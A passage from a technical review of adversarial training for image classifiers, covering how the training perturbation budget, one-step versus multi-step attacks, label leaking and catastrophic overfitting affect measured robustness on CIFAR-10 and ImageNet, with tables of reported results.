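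*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) tested a much larger increase, doubling the training budget. The table gives its results for PGD training of a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network. GAMA is a 100-step gradient attack, and Square is a query attack that uses random search.

| Training budget | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 12/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
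|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 81.12% | 48.58% | 30.84% | 15.77% | 26.47% |
| 10/255 | 79.38% | 48.68% | 32.40% | 18.18% | 28.29% |
| 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.21% | 36.95% | 26.73% | 32.25% |

Raising the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers clean accuracy by 16 points but lowers accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255 by only 2.4 points. At an attack budget of 16/255, the same change raises accuracy by 11 points against GAMA and almost 6 against Square. Training at 10/255 and training at 8/255 give similar accuracy against attacks at 8/255, with a negligible difference of 0.1 points. For standard PGD training, accuracy is therefore fairly flat around its peak, and a developer who trains slightly too strongly loses little robustness at the smaller attack budget.

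The test attack can change which training budget looks best. Against Square at 12/255, the three networks had accuracies of 40.82%, 41.46% and 40.53%, so the one trained at 10/255 was narrowly ahead. All three made more errors against GAMA, and the network trained at 16/255 was well ahead. GAMA's ranking is more reliable because its measurements are closer to the true accuracies.

A larger training budget made some variants of adversarial training less accurate at both attack budgets. TRADES trains a network to classify clean pictures correctly and to keep its predictions similar when an attacker perturbs the pictures. When Addepalli and colleagues raised its training budget from 8/255 to 16/255, accuracy fell from 49.42% to 35.12% against AutoAttack at 8/255, and from 19.27% to 10.10% against GAMA at 16/255. TRADES was therefore more accurate against the 16/255 attack when trained at half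 that budget. The attack that TRADES uses in training probably contributed. It maximises the difference between the network's predictions for the clean and perturbed pictures, which Addepalli and colleagues found to be weaker than maximising cross-entropy.

### Limited capacity and harder optimisation

If the training budget is too small, the network never trains on the larger perturbations that the attacker will use. If the budget is too large, several things can go wrong, including that the network may be too small for it. Adversarial training requires the right answer throughout a region around each picture, rather than at one point as in ordinary training, and that region grows with the budget. Yu, Zhou and colleagues found in *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2022) that training at 40/255 collapsed on a ResNet-18 but proceeded normally on the much larger WideResNet-34-10. This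 suggests that larger networks can be trained at larger budgets, though it doesn't show that their best budget for an attack at 8/255 is any higher.

A network may also be large enough to represent a robust classifier while training fails to find one. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, illustrate the difficulty with a model that has one weight $\theta$ and one input $x=1$. The loss is $\log(1+e^{\theta x})$, so training should make $\theta$ as negative as possible. An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can move the input anywhere between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and the worst-case loss is

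$$\log\!\big(1+e^{\theta+\epsilon|\theta|}\big).$$

The slope of this curve jumps at $\theta=0$, from $(1-\epsilon)/2$ just to the left to $(1+\epsilon)/2$ just to the right. With a budget of $\epsilon=0.6$, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, so gradient descent still moves $\theta$ to the left, which is the correct direction. With a budget of 1.2, the slopes are −0.1 and 1.1. The loss then rises in both directions from zero, so training settles there and the model gives the same output for every input.

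The size of the corner grows with the budget, and something similar happens in deep networks. A tiny change in the weights can make a completely different perturbation the worst one, and the training gradient then jumps. Under smoothness assumptions, Liu and colleagues bound the change in the gradient between two sets of weights by

$$\|\nabla L_\epsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla L_\epsilon(\theta_2)\|\le L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\epsilon L_{\theta x}.$$

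$L_{\theta\theta}$ limits how quickly the gradient changes with the weights, and $L_{\theta x}$ limits how quickly it changes with the image. The first term vanishes as the two sets of weights approach each other, but the second remains proportional to the training budget.

Their CIFAR-10 experiments are consistent with this analysis. As the training budget rose from 0 to 8/255, the network moved away from its initial weights more slowly, and the gradients at the end of training were larger. Training also ended at sharper minima, where small changes in the weights raise the loss more.

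Capacity and optimisation are hard to separate in practice, because small networks are also harder to train. Many networks use units that are inactive, meaning they output zero, when their input is negative. Adversarial training favours inactive units, since a constant zero doesn't respond to perturbations. If a whole layer becomes inactive for every training image, no gradient reaches the layers before it, and the layers after it produce a constant output. Liu and colleagues found this more often in small networks, and it usually happens when the training budget is large.

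### Too few training examples

A larger training budget can also lower robust accuracy when data is scarce. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) proves this for directed attacks, which are aimed directly at the information that distinguishes the classes.

In their linear problem, the classes are $y=\pm1$ and the first feature is exactly $yr/2$. The other $d-1$ features are pure noise, and we can set their standard deviation to 1. The attacker can change only the first feature, by less than $r/2$, so the attack never reverses the true class. A classifier that used only the first feature would make no errors.

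The difficulty is that there are $n$ training examples and more noise features than examples. By chance, some combination of the noise features also separates the training examples perfectly. Clarysse and colleagues study the classifier that separates the perturbed examples by the widest margin, and it uses both kinds of feature:

1. The training attack moves each example towards the boundary, which shrinks the useful first feature from $r/2$ to $r/2-\epsilon_{\text{train}}$. The noise features stay the same.
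2. The classifier's weights on the first feature and on the noise are in the ratio $(r/2-\epsilon_{\text{train}}):\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the margin available from noise alone, roughly $\sqrt{(d-1)/n}$.
3. On a new example, the test attack leaves $r/2-\epsilon_{\text{test}}$ of the first feature, and the noise is as likely to mislead as to help.

The robust accuracy is therefore

$$A=\Phi\!\left(\frac{(r/2-\epsilon_{\text{test}})(r/2-\epsilon_{\text{train}})}{\gamma}\right).$$

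Every increase in the training budget lowers accuracy, whatever the attack budget. With $r=12$, 1,000 features and 50 examples, $\gamma$ is about 4.5. Against an attack budget of 4.5, ordinary training gives an accuracy of about 98%, while training at the same budget as the attack gives about 69%. Stronger training does worse here because it removes weight from the only useful feature, whereas in the earlier Gaussian example it removed weight from weak features that the attacker could overturn.

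The proof assumes a linear classifier, noiseless labels, fewer examples than dimensions, and an attack along the useful direction. Clarysse and colleagues also saw the effect in deep networks. They let the attacker darken or brighten the bird in photographs of land and water birds. Adversarial training lowered robust accuracy with fewer than 200 training pictures and raised it with more. They found the same reversal on CIFAR-10 when the attacker covered a 2 × 2 patch of the picture.

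These results are weaker evidence about ordinary $\ell_\infty$ attacks on the full CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images. In Gowal and colleagues' experiment there, extra images raised robust accuracy by 7.6 points at an unchanged training budget. But the gain from using a larger budget shrank, when it should have grown if a shortage of data were what kept the best training budget low.

### Perturbations that change what the picture shows

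Adversarial training assumes that the correct label stays the same everywhere within the training budget, which can be false at large budgets. Addepalli and colleagues show a picture of a frog that an attack has altered by up to 16/255. The result looks partly like a deer, but training still requires the label "frog". This conflicts with the requirement to label real deer as deer. Addepalli and colleagues blame this conflict for the large drop in clean accuracy.

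The problem gets worse as the network becomes more robust. Attacks on an ordinary network mostly add patterns that people see as noise. A robust network is less sensitive to such noise, so an attacker has to add visible features of another class. Because the training attack targets the current network, successful training produces more of these ambiguous pictures.

Some pictures can be perturbed more than others before their correct label changes. In Addepalli and colleagues' examples, high-contrast pictures still look like their original class at 24/255, while low-contrast ones look like another class at 16/255. A single training budget can therefore be too large for some pictures and needlessly small for others.

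Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, cite a finding that typical budgets are much smaller than the distance between pictures of different classes. An attacker with such a budget can't turn a frog picture into any deer picture in the dataset. This doesn't rule out the explanation above, because a person can see a deer in a picture that is far from any particular photograph of one. But it does make label changes unlikely to be a problem at 8/255, where Addepalli and colleagues also consider the perturbations imperceptible.

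Their own method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT), provides a partial test. It trains in the usual way up to 12/255, then alternates between two kinds of attack. The first penalizes visible change, and the network is trained to keep its original prediction. The second has no such penalty, and the network is trained toward a blend of its predictions for the clean picture and a more heavily perturbed version, which allows its prediction to shift partly, for example from frog to deer.

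Removing the visibility penalty and blended targets while keeping the budget schedule lowered clean accuracy from 80.24% to 77.16% and accuracy against GAMA at 8/255 from 51.40% to 50.49%, but raised accuracy against GAMA at 16/255 from 22.73% to 24.93%. These changes would be expected if some training images had the wrong label, though simply making the training attack gentler could have a similar effect. Better evidence is that OA-AT's advantage over a strong competing method was larger on high-contrast test images, where even a large perturbation leaves the true label intact.

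Label changes also complicate the test. If an attack makes a frog look like a deer to a person, a network that answers "deer" is marked wrong, even though the answer is reasonable. Addepalli and colleagues therefore rely mainly on query attacks at 16/255, which leave the picture recognisable. The 11-point gain against GAMA from training at 16/255 may come partly from the network ignoring changes that a person would notice.

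### Very large budgets and robust overfitting

In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks partway through and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps improving. This pattern, called robust overfitting, gets worse as the training budget rises to 8/255 and becomes milder beyond that.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) explains this through features that several classes share, such as the wheels on cars and trucks. Wheels help a network rule out birds and frogs, but they also raise the score for "truck" when the picture shows a car. Late in training, the network can lower its training loss further by relying less on wheels and more on features that only one class has. It then does worse on new pictures, where the shared features would have helped.

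According to Wei and colleagues, a network trained at a very large budget learns fewer shared features to begin with, so it has fewer to forget. They prove for a simplified linear model that training gives shared features no weight once the budget passes a threshold, although some weight on them would always improve robust accuracy. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they measure reliance on shared features with a similarity score between classes.

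| Training budget | Similarity score, best → last | Robust accuracy, best → last | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 25.6 → 9.0 | 47.8% → 42.5% | 5.3 points |
| 12/255 | 18.9 → 8.7 | 38.7% → 34.1% | 4.6 points |
| 16/255 | 17.5 → 8.4 | 31.3% → 28.1% | 3.2 points |

The accuracies fall so steeply down the table that each network probably faced an attack at its own training budget, so they don't show which budget is best against a fixed attack. The last column shows smaller drops for networks trained at larger budgets, but that may be mainly because their best accuracies were lower. As a share of the best accuracy, the three drops are similar, at about 11%, 12% and 10%. Yu and colleagues' results are more convincing because they kept the attack at 8/255.

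### Budgets that adapt to the picture and the network

Yu and colleagues' method, like Wong and colleagues', increases the budget separately for each picture. The training attack starts at zero and adds 2/255 at a time, with three PGD steps at each size. The attack stops when the loss reaches a target or the budget reaches a maximum. A target loss of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of about 22% for the correct label. As the network becomes more robust, the attack needs larger perturbations to reach the same loss, so the budget adapts to the stage of training and to the network's capacity.

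The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an attack budget of 8/255. The loss target is 1.5 in every row except the first. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest robustness during training, and "last" is the network at the end of training.

| Maximum training budget | Clean, best | PGD-20, best | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255, standard PGD training | 82.02% | 52.59% | 48.23% | 42.88% |
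| 10/255 | 80.81% | 53.63% | 47.83% | 44.67% |
| 14/255 | 76.80% | 55.59% | 48.61% | 46.46% |
| 18/255 | 73.89% | 56.49% | 47.64% | 45.66% |
| 20/255 | 71.89% | 56.11% | 45.96% | 44.94% |

A tester using only 20-step PGD would choose a maximum training budget of 18/255 and report a gain of almost four points over standard training. Under AutoAttack, accuracy peaks at 14/255 and the network trained at 18/255 does slightly worse than the standard one, so most of the larger budget's apparent benefit came from using the weaker test.

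At the end of training, every larger maximum, even 20/255, beats standard training, because robust overfitting has lowered the standard network's robust accuracy by more than five points. If the developer keeps the best checkpoint instead, most of that advantage disappears. Yu and colleagues' best setting, with a maximum of 14/255 and a loss target of 1.7, improved AutoAttack accuracy by 4.29 points at the last checkpoint and 0.63 at the best, where it also lowered clean accuracy by 5.65 points.

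They also combined the method with AWP, which perturbs the network's weights during training and reduces overfitting by itself. The best maximum budget with AWP was only 9/255. It raised the best checkpoint's accuracy from 49.96% to 50.67% but hardly changed the last checkpoint's. The best training budget evidently depends on what else the developer does to prevent overfitting.

Other methods change the budget over time without adapting it to individual images. Liu and colleagues increased it gradually from zero to its final value. On CIFAR-10, with a final budget of 8/255, a linear increase raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 42.74% to 44.31% against a gradient attack with an adaptive step size. They also split training into three periods, restarted the schedule in each, and combined the three resulting networks. That brought accuracy to about 50%, only about half a point higher than combining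 three networks in the same way with a fixed budget.

On MNIST, Liu and colleagues successfully trained at a budget of 0.4, where the earlier attempts to retrain the Madry network had failed. Even with a fixed budget, their network kept 80.4% accuracy against Square, the strongest of their attacks, and increasing the budget gradually raised this to about 83%.

Addepalli and colleagues compared several methods with a maximum budget of 16/255. Friendly adversarial training stops the attack on each image soon after it succeeds, but lets it go further as training progresses. Extended adversarial training starts from a network trained at 8/255 and finishes with five passes through the data at 16/255.

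| Method, maximum budget 16/255 | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at a fixed budget | 64.93% | 46.21% | 26.73% | 32.25% |
| Friendly | 75.27% | 47.34% | 22.93% | 29.47% |
| Extended, with PGD | 72.04% | 48.80% | 23.01% | 30.21% |
| OA-AT | 80.24% | 50.88% | 22.73% | 31.16% |

All three adaptive methods recover much of the clean accuracy and do better at the smaller attack budget, but none matches fixed-budget training at the largest attack budget, 16/255. OA-AT has the best tradeoff between robustness at 16/255 and accuracy elsewhere.

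Part of OA-AT's improvement comes from its schedule, which holds the budget at 4/255 for the first quarter of training and then raises it steadily to 16/255. Without the special treatment of label changes, this schedule gave 77.16% clean accuracy, compared with 71.64% for a fixed budget of 16/255. Accuracy against GAMA rose by 2.9 points at 8/255 and fell by one point at 16/255. The gradual start may have made the optimisation easier, but some of the gain could also come from training less at 16/255, since the schedule's average budget is 8.5/255.

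### More inner steps at the same budget

A developer can also strengthen training by searching the same region more thoroughly. Wang and Zhang compared two CIFAR-10 networks trained with PGD at 8/255, one using seven steps of 2/255 and the other two steps of 8/255. The seven-step network had 88.0% clean accuracy and 47.2% accuracy against 100-step PGD, compared with 88.2% and 46.2% for the two-step network. The additional steps raised accuracy under attack by about one point but required well over twice as many gradient computations per training batch. The comparison used only gradient attacks, so the difference in true robust accuracy could be larger.

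An attack with two large steps isn't necessarily weak, since the steps can carry a perturbation from one side of the allowed region to the other. The loss that the steps maximise may matter more than the number of steps. When Gowal and colleagues changed only the loss inside the training attack, accuracy at 8/255 was 50.80% with cross-entropy and 48.79% with the margin loss. Under a weaker test, 40-step PGD, the margin loss had given higher accuracy, at 54.72% compared with 53.87% for cross-entropy.

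With very little data, a more thorough search during training can lower robust accuracy. Clarysse and colleagues found this for an attacker who covers a patch of the picture, when they checked more patch positions for each training picture. But large budgets do seem to require more than one step. On ImageNet at 16/255, Wang and Zhang's one-step training failed, and they had to use two steps of 8/255.

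## Why can accuracy rise with the attack budget after one-step training?

Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with FGSM and found that attacking it with FGSM raised its accuracy. They trained and tested a second network with a different one-step attack, which moves each picture towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The budgets in the table are in units of 1/255.

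| Attack used in training and testing | Clean | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

At a budget of 8, the first network is 12 points more accurate under attack than on clean pictures. True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so the attack must be failing.

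### Label leaking

FGSM computes its gradient from the loss on the true label, so the perturbation depends on that label. If the dependence is regular enough, the network can learn to recognise the perturbation and infer the label from it. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. They count a label as leaked if the network classifies a picture correctly after an attack that used the true label, but incorrectly after the corresponding attack that did not.

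Accuracy can rise above its clean value because a picture altered by FGSM contains a trace of the true label as well as the picture's own evidence about the class. An attack that ignores the true label can't add this trace. The network can already identify its own least likely class from the clean picture, so a step towards that class adds no new information. In the second row of the table, accuracy stays below its clean value at every budget.

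The effect also vanishes with iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that these attacks produce perturbations that are more varied and harder for the network to recognise. Another likely reason is that an iterative attack keeps recomputing the gradient, so it can move away from perturbations that help the network, where the loss is low.

For testing, Kurakin and colleagues recommend building the attack with the network's predicted label instead of the true label. Training on attacks built this way gave 40.0% to 43.2% accuracy under FGSM, hardly better than the 36.7% to 40.7% of an undefended network. Training on attacks that target the least likely class or a random class gave 72% to 77%.

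Label leaking is much rarer on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the adversarially trained network of Goodfellow and colleagues and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits. FGSM caused far more errors than that, which explains why no one had noticed the effect.

### An example with a hidden pattern

Leaking doesn't explain every rise. The second network's accuracy also goes up slightly, from 72.8% at a budget of 2 to 73.4% at 8, although its attack never used the true label. A small artificial example shows how accuracy can rise with the budget, with or without a leak.

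Let the correct class be $y=+1$ or $y=-1$, and let the network predict the sign of $g+\varphi(z)$. The score $g$ comes from the visible content of the picture, and $z$ measures a faint pattern that is absent from clean pictures, so $z=0$ before the attack. The attacker can change only $z$, and a change of 1 uses the full training budget. Suppose training has produced

$$\varphi(z)=4z-8z^3.$$

The slope at $z=0$ is positive, so FGSM moves $z$ towards $-y$. A short move in that direction lowers the score of the correct class, but a full-size move raises it because $\varphi(-y)=4y$.

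Take five pictures for which $yg$ is −2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. The network misclassifies only the first of them without an attack.

| Attack budget (share of training budget) | FGSM, true label | FGSM, predicted label | Many small steps | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% |
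| 1 | 100% | 80% | 40% | 0% |

Both FGSM curves rise after 0.4 because the full-size step passes over the harmful values of $z$. The true label matters only in the last row, where using it in the attack makes the model classify the first picture correctly and raises accuracy above 80%. Without the label, accuracy doesn't exceed its clean value, but it still rises back to that value from 40%.

The attack with small steps stops at about 0.41, where the loss peaks, so its accuracy curve never rises. But it still misses the worst perturbation. At the full budget, an attacker can create the pattern that indicates the wrong class by setting $z=y$, and the model then misclassifies all five pictures. A search that starts from the clean picture misses this perturbation because the first part of the move favors the correct class.

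### Overshooting on an undefended network

A one-step curve can rise even when the network has had no adversarial training. The next table gives more of Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet results. The "one-step-trained" network was trained on adversarial examples made with a single step towards the least likely class.

| Test attack | Network | Clean | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
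| One step, least likely class | Undefended | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One step, least likely class | One-step-trained | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, least likely class | Undefended | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative, least likely class | One-step-trained | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Iterative, true label | Undefended | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
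| Iterative, true label | One-step-trained | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

In the first row, accuracy rises by 2.3 points between budgets 8 and 16. Both tests used the same 50,000 pictures, so the smaller attack fooled the network on at least 1,150 pictures that the larger one left correctly classified. Kurakin and colleagues don't give a cause, but overshooting is a likely one. Along a fixed direction, we can approximate the loss after a step of size $t$ by

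$$L(t)=L(0)+at-\tfrac12 bt^2,$$

where $a$ is the slope at the clean picture and $b$ is the rate at which the slope falls. The loss peaks at $t=a/b$ and returns to its clean value at $2a/b$. With $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, in units of 1/255, it peaks at 5 and is back where it started at 10. A step of 16 leaves the loss lower than it was on the clean picture.

Overshooting also depends on the direction of the step. When Kurakin and colleagues attacked an undefended network with FGSM, accuracy fell steadily, from 40.7% at a budget of 2 to 36.7% at 16.

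The one-step-trained network's accuracy stays near 74% at every budget when the test uses the attack it trained on. At the largest budget, an iterative attack towards the same kind of target takes about 20 steps of 1/255 and reduces its accuracy to 1.5%. At least 72 of every 100 pictures are therefore classified correctly under the one-step attack but wrongly under the iterative one.

The iterative attack on the true label leaves accuracy at 23.2%, so it also misses many errors. By that test, one-step training made the network slightly less robust than the undefended one. The next section explains why multi-step attacks can also fail.

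### Catastrophic overfitting

Some networks do become robust under one-step training, then lose that robustness within a few passes through the data (epochs). Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) trained CIFAR-10 networks for 200 epochs with an attack budget of 8/255, using FGSM from a random starting point. After training, the networks had 84.5% accuracy on clean images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.1% under 50-step PGD. Accuracy was 80.8% under a transfer attack built on an undefended network, so that attack would not have exposed the failure either.

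Part of the 95.1% seems to come from label leaking. When Kim and colleagues attacked only the pictures the network had classified correctly, accuracy was 84.4%. The other 11 points, approximately, came from pictures the network got wrong until FGSM altered them.

In Kim and colleagues' account, the collapse develops as follows:

1. At first the loss is close to linear within the budget, and FGSM does nearly as much damage as PGD.
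2. Training lowers the loss at the full-size FGSM step. It never checks the points between that step and the clean picture, and on some pictures a stretch of errors opens up there.
3. FGSM steps over these errors, so they no longer contribute to the training loss, and further training doesn't repair them.
4. The stretch of errors widens. PGD lands inside it and fools the network with smaller perturbations than before.

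The measurements fit this explanation. As PGD accuracy fell, the average PGD perturbation shrank and the input gradient grew to about 35 times its earlier size, a sign that the loss had become steep and sharply curved.

Kim and colleagues call the result a distorted decision boundary, and they measure how common it is. Let $S_N$ be the set of pictures that the network classifies correctly both clean and at the full FGSM step. Let $S_D$ be the set of pictures that it misclassifies at some fraction $k$ of that step, with $0<k<1$. The distortion is

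$$d=\frac{|S_D\cap S_N|}{|S_N|}.$$

In the hidden-pattern example, the classifier gets four pictures right at both ends of the step but gets two of those wrong in between, so the distortion is 50%. For real networks, Kim and colleagues checked 100 points along the step for each picture. Distortion appeared at the 22nd epoch, when PGD accuracy dropped. It vanished around the 45th, when robustness came back, and returned for good after about the 72nd. Networks trained with two-step PGD or TRADES never showed distortion.

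Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli measured how accuracy changed with the size of the FGSM step for a network trained at 8/255 using FGSM without a random start. Before the collapse at about the 13th epoch, accuracy fell as the step grew. After the collapse, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full step, or 1.6/255, and rose as the step approached its full size.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's records of individual training batches complicate this explanation, however. PGD accuracy started falling about 140 batches into the period they examined and had reached zero by batch 392. Meanwhile, FGSM accuracy rose at every step size they tracked, including 20% of the full step, where it began to fall only later. In this run, the network lost its robustness to PGD before the dip along the FGSM direction appeared, so the dip may be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. They conclude that the cause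 is still unclear.

They also found a collapse in which accuracy doesn't rise with the attack budget. They trained a network with single-step DeepFool, which sets the step length separately for each picture. This network also lost its robustness to PGD, though more slowly. Larger steps remained more harmful than smaller ones throughout, but DeepFool's steps had become too short to fool the network. A tester who looked only for accuracy rising with the budget would have missed this collapse.

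### The training budgets at which collapse begins

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, cutting the learning rate twice. They saw plain FGSM collapse at training budgets above 5/255, and a random start raised that limit to 8/255. They report that Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found slightly higher limits, 6/255 and 9/255, with a learning rate that rises and then falls. The random-start runs also used different step sizes. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli set the step equal to the budget, while Andriushchenko and Flammarion set it to 1.25 times the budget.

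Step size itself affects whether a network collapses. With a random start and a budget of 8/255, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's networks collapsed when the step was larger than the budget. At 16/255, they collapsed when the step was larger than half the budget.

The limits also change with the network and the data. *SORA* reports random-start training at 8/255 in several settings, with three runs each. On CIFAR-10, one ResNet variant kept 42.48% accuracy against AutoAttack, but a wider network fell to zero. The ordinary ResNet-18 averaged 14.15% with a standard deviation of 20.01 points, which is what one run at about 42% and two at zero would give. A developer who trained that network only once could have concluded either that 8/255 was safe or that it could not work.

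### Checking points, aligning gradients and adding noise

Kim and colleagues address this by checking the points that FGSM skips. Their method computes the FGSM direction once, divides the step into $c$ equal parts and runs the network at each division. It then trains on the nearest point that the network misclassifies, or on the full-size step if there is none. The extra checks need no gradients, so they take fairly little compute.

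Choosing a perturbation length for each picture seems to matter, beyond shortening the average perturbation. Kim and colleagues ran ordinary random-start training with the same budget for every picture, matching their method's average in each epoch, and it still collapsed.

A second remedy, GradAlign, makes the one-step approximation more accurate. It adds a penalty to the training loss,

$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(x),\,\nabla_x \ell(x+\eta)\big),$$

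where $\eta$ is random noise within the budget. The penalty is zero when the gradient at the clean picture and the gradient at the noisy one point the same way. If the gradient were the same everywhere within the budget, FGSM would be exact. Kim and colleagues compared both remedies with PGD training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Training time |
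|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 84.5% | 95.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 hours |
| Checking three points | 87.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 3.9 hours |
| GradAlign | 83.9% | 44.3% | 31.7% | 30.9% | 13.6 hours |
| PGD, two steps | 86.6% | 49.7% | 36.0% | 34.8% | 4.5 hours |
| PGD, seven steps | 84.4% | 51.5% | 40.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 hours |

A tester who saw only the FGSM column would pick the first method, which leads there by more than 40 points. Both remedies prevent the collapse, but two-step PGD does at least as well as either and takes only slightly longer than checking three points. The 2.5-point lead of two-step PGD over checking three points is about the size of the variation between runs.

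Starting the attack from random noise is the remedy that takes the least computation. Suppose the starting point is uniform within the budget, the step equals the budget and the result is clipped back to the allowed range. Half of the colour values then change by the full budget in the gradient's direction, and the changes to the rest are spread evenly between zero and the full budget. The average change is 75% of the budget. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli report that Andriushchenko and Flammarion credited the random start's success to these smaller perturbations.

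Larger perturbations can also work. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli left out the clipping, which lets some colour values move by up to twice the budget. Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 rose from 43.57% to 47.56%, and training stayed stable up to 11/255. N-FGSM also leaves out the clipping, and it doubles the noise. Small average perturbation size can't explain why either method works. The comparison with clipped training isn't quite even, because unclipped training has a larger budget than its nominal 8/255, which can itself help a little.

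*SORA* argues that the key is to vary the step size, because the network then can't adapt to any one size. Variation alone can't be enough, since Kurakin and colleagues varied the budget randomly and their network remained vulnerable to iterative attacks.

### Starting from a robust network

All of these networks started training from random weights. Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing network on new data, seems much less prone to collapse. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, fine-tuned transformer networks already adversarially trained on ImageNet on five smaller datasets. Training with plain FGSM did not collapse at 4/255 or 8/255.

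With one of the two transformers, at a budget of 4/255, accuracy under 10-step PGD was on average 0.39 points lower after FGSM fine-tuning than after PGD fine-tuning. At 8/255, it was 1.39 points lower. FGSM fine-tuning took about a quarter of the time. These figures come from the best point during training, so accuracy could have collapsed later. Zhao and Bagchi also ran AutoAttack on two of the datasets and found an average gap of at most 0.5 points. This makes it unlikely that FGSM fine-tuning had only taught the networks to resist weak attacks.

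The remedies above did not improve average robust accuracy in this setting. On photographs from 257 categories, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, it was 53.68% with plain FGSM, 53.28% with a random start and 53.68% with GradAlign, which took 51% longer.

At larger budgets, the outcome depended on how much of the network Zhao and Bagchi trained. When they updated every weight, overfitting began at 12/255, and by 16/255 FGSM was 10 points behind PGD. When they updated only the final layer, FGSM training stayed stable up to 32/255. They suggest that freezing most of the weights limits how far the network's features can change. This is plausible, because the final layer can do little to curve the loss surface when the earlier layers are frozen.

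Even without a collapse, a one-step attack can be too weak to train against. At 32/255, the network with the FGSM-trained final layer was only half as robust as its PGD-trained counterpart. Zhao and Bagchi found that, as the budget grows, FGSM perturbations become less similar to PGD perturbations and cause a smaller fraction of the loss that PGD causes.

### Adapting the step to the curvature

SORA, the 2026 method, tries to stop the training attack from overshooting. It compares the slope of the loss before and after the step, both measured along the FGSM direction. If $v$ is the later slope divided by the earlier one, the quadratic approximation above gives $v=1-bs/a$ for a step of size $s$. The loss then peaks at

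$$\frac{a}{b}=\frac{s}{1-v}.$$

In the earlier example, with $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, the slope after a step of 8 is −0.6. The formula gives $8/1.6=5$, which is where the loss peaks.

In practice, SORA replaces $s$ in the numerator with a constant, averages $v$ over recent batches and caps the step at twice the training budget. It then draws a separate step for each colour value, between zero and the calculated size. Training already computes almost everything SORA needs, so it adds very little computation.

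A related measure, the cosine between the input gradients before and after the step, gives early warning of a collapse. It drops towards zero when the loss surface bends sharply. In one FGSM run, it began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated.

*SORA* compares networks trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under attacks of five other sizes. The column headings below are attack budgets.

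| Training method | Test attack | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | 38.17% | 91.33% | 58.07% | 49.33% | 41.18% |
| FGSM | PGD | 0.19% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| FGSM, random start | PGD | 71.76% | 62.72% | 41.89% | 24.40% | 10.64% |
| GradAlign | PGD | 71.61% | 61.64% | 42.04% | 23.44% | 10.49% |
| N-FGSM | PGD | 69.08% | 61.35% | 44.31% | 27.94% | 14.21% |
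| SORA | PGD | 68.97% | 62.72% | 43.97% | 28.45% | 14.17% |
| PGD, ten steps | PGD | 70.50% | 63.10% | 45.94% | 30.32% | 16.96% |

The first two rows describe the same kind of collapsed network. Under FGSM, its accuracy rises by 53 points between 3/255 and 5/255, while under PGD it is practically zero at both. FGSM accuracy peaks at 5/255, below the training budget, so the network has done something more complicated than memorise the full-size step. *SORA* calls this epsilon overfitting and shows that the peak moves to larger attack budgets as the training budget grows.

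Among the networks that didn't collapse, SORA and N-FGSM are never more than 1.4 points apart. Ten-step PGD training beats every one-step method at 5/255 and above. On CIFAR-10, SORA's step was at its cap almost all the time, so its adaptive part had little effect there.

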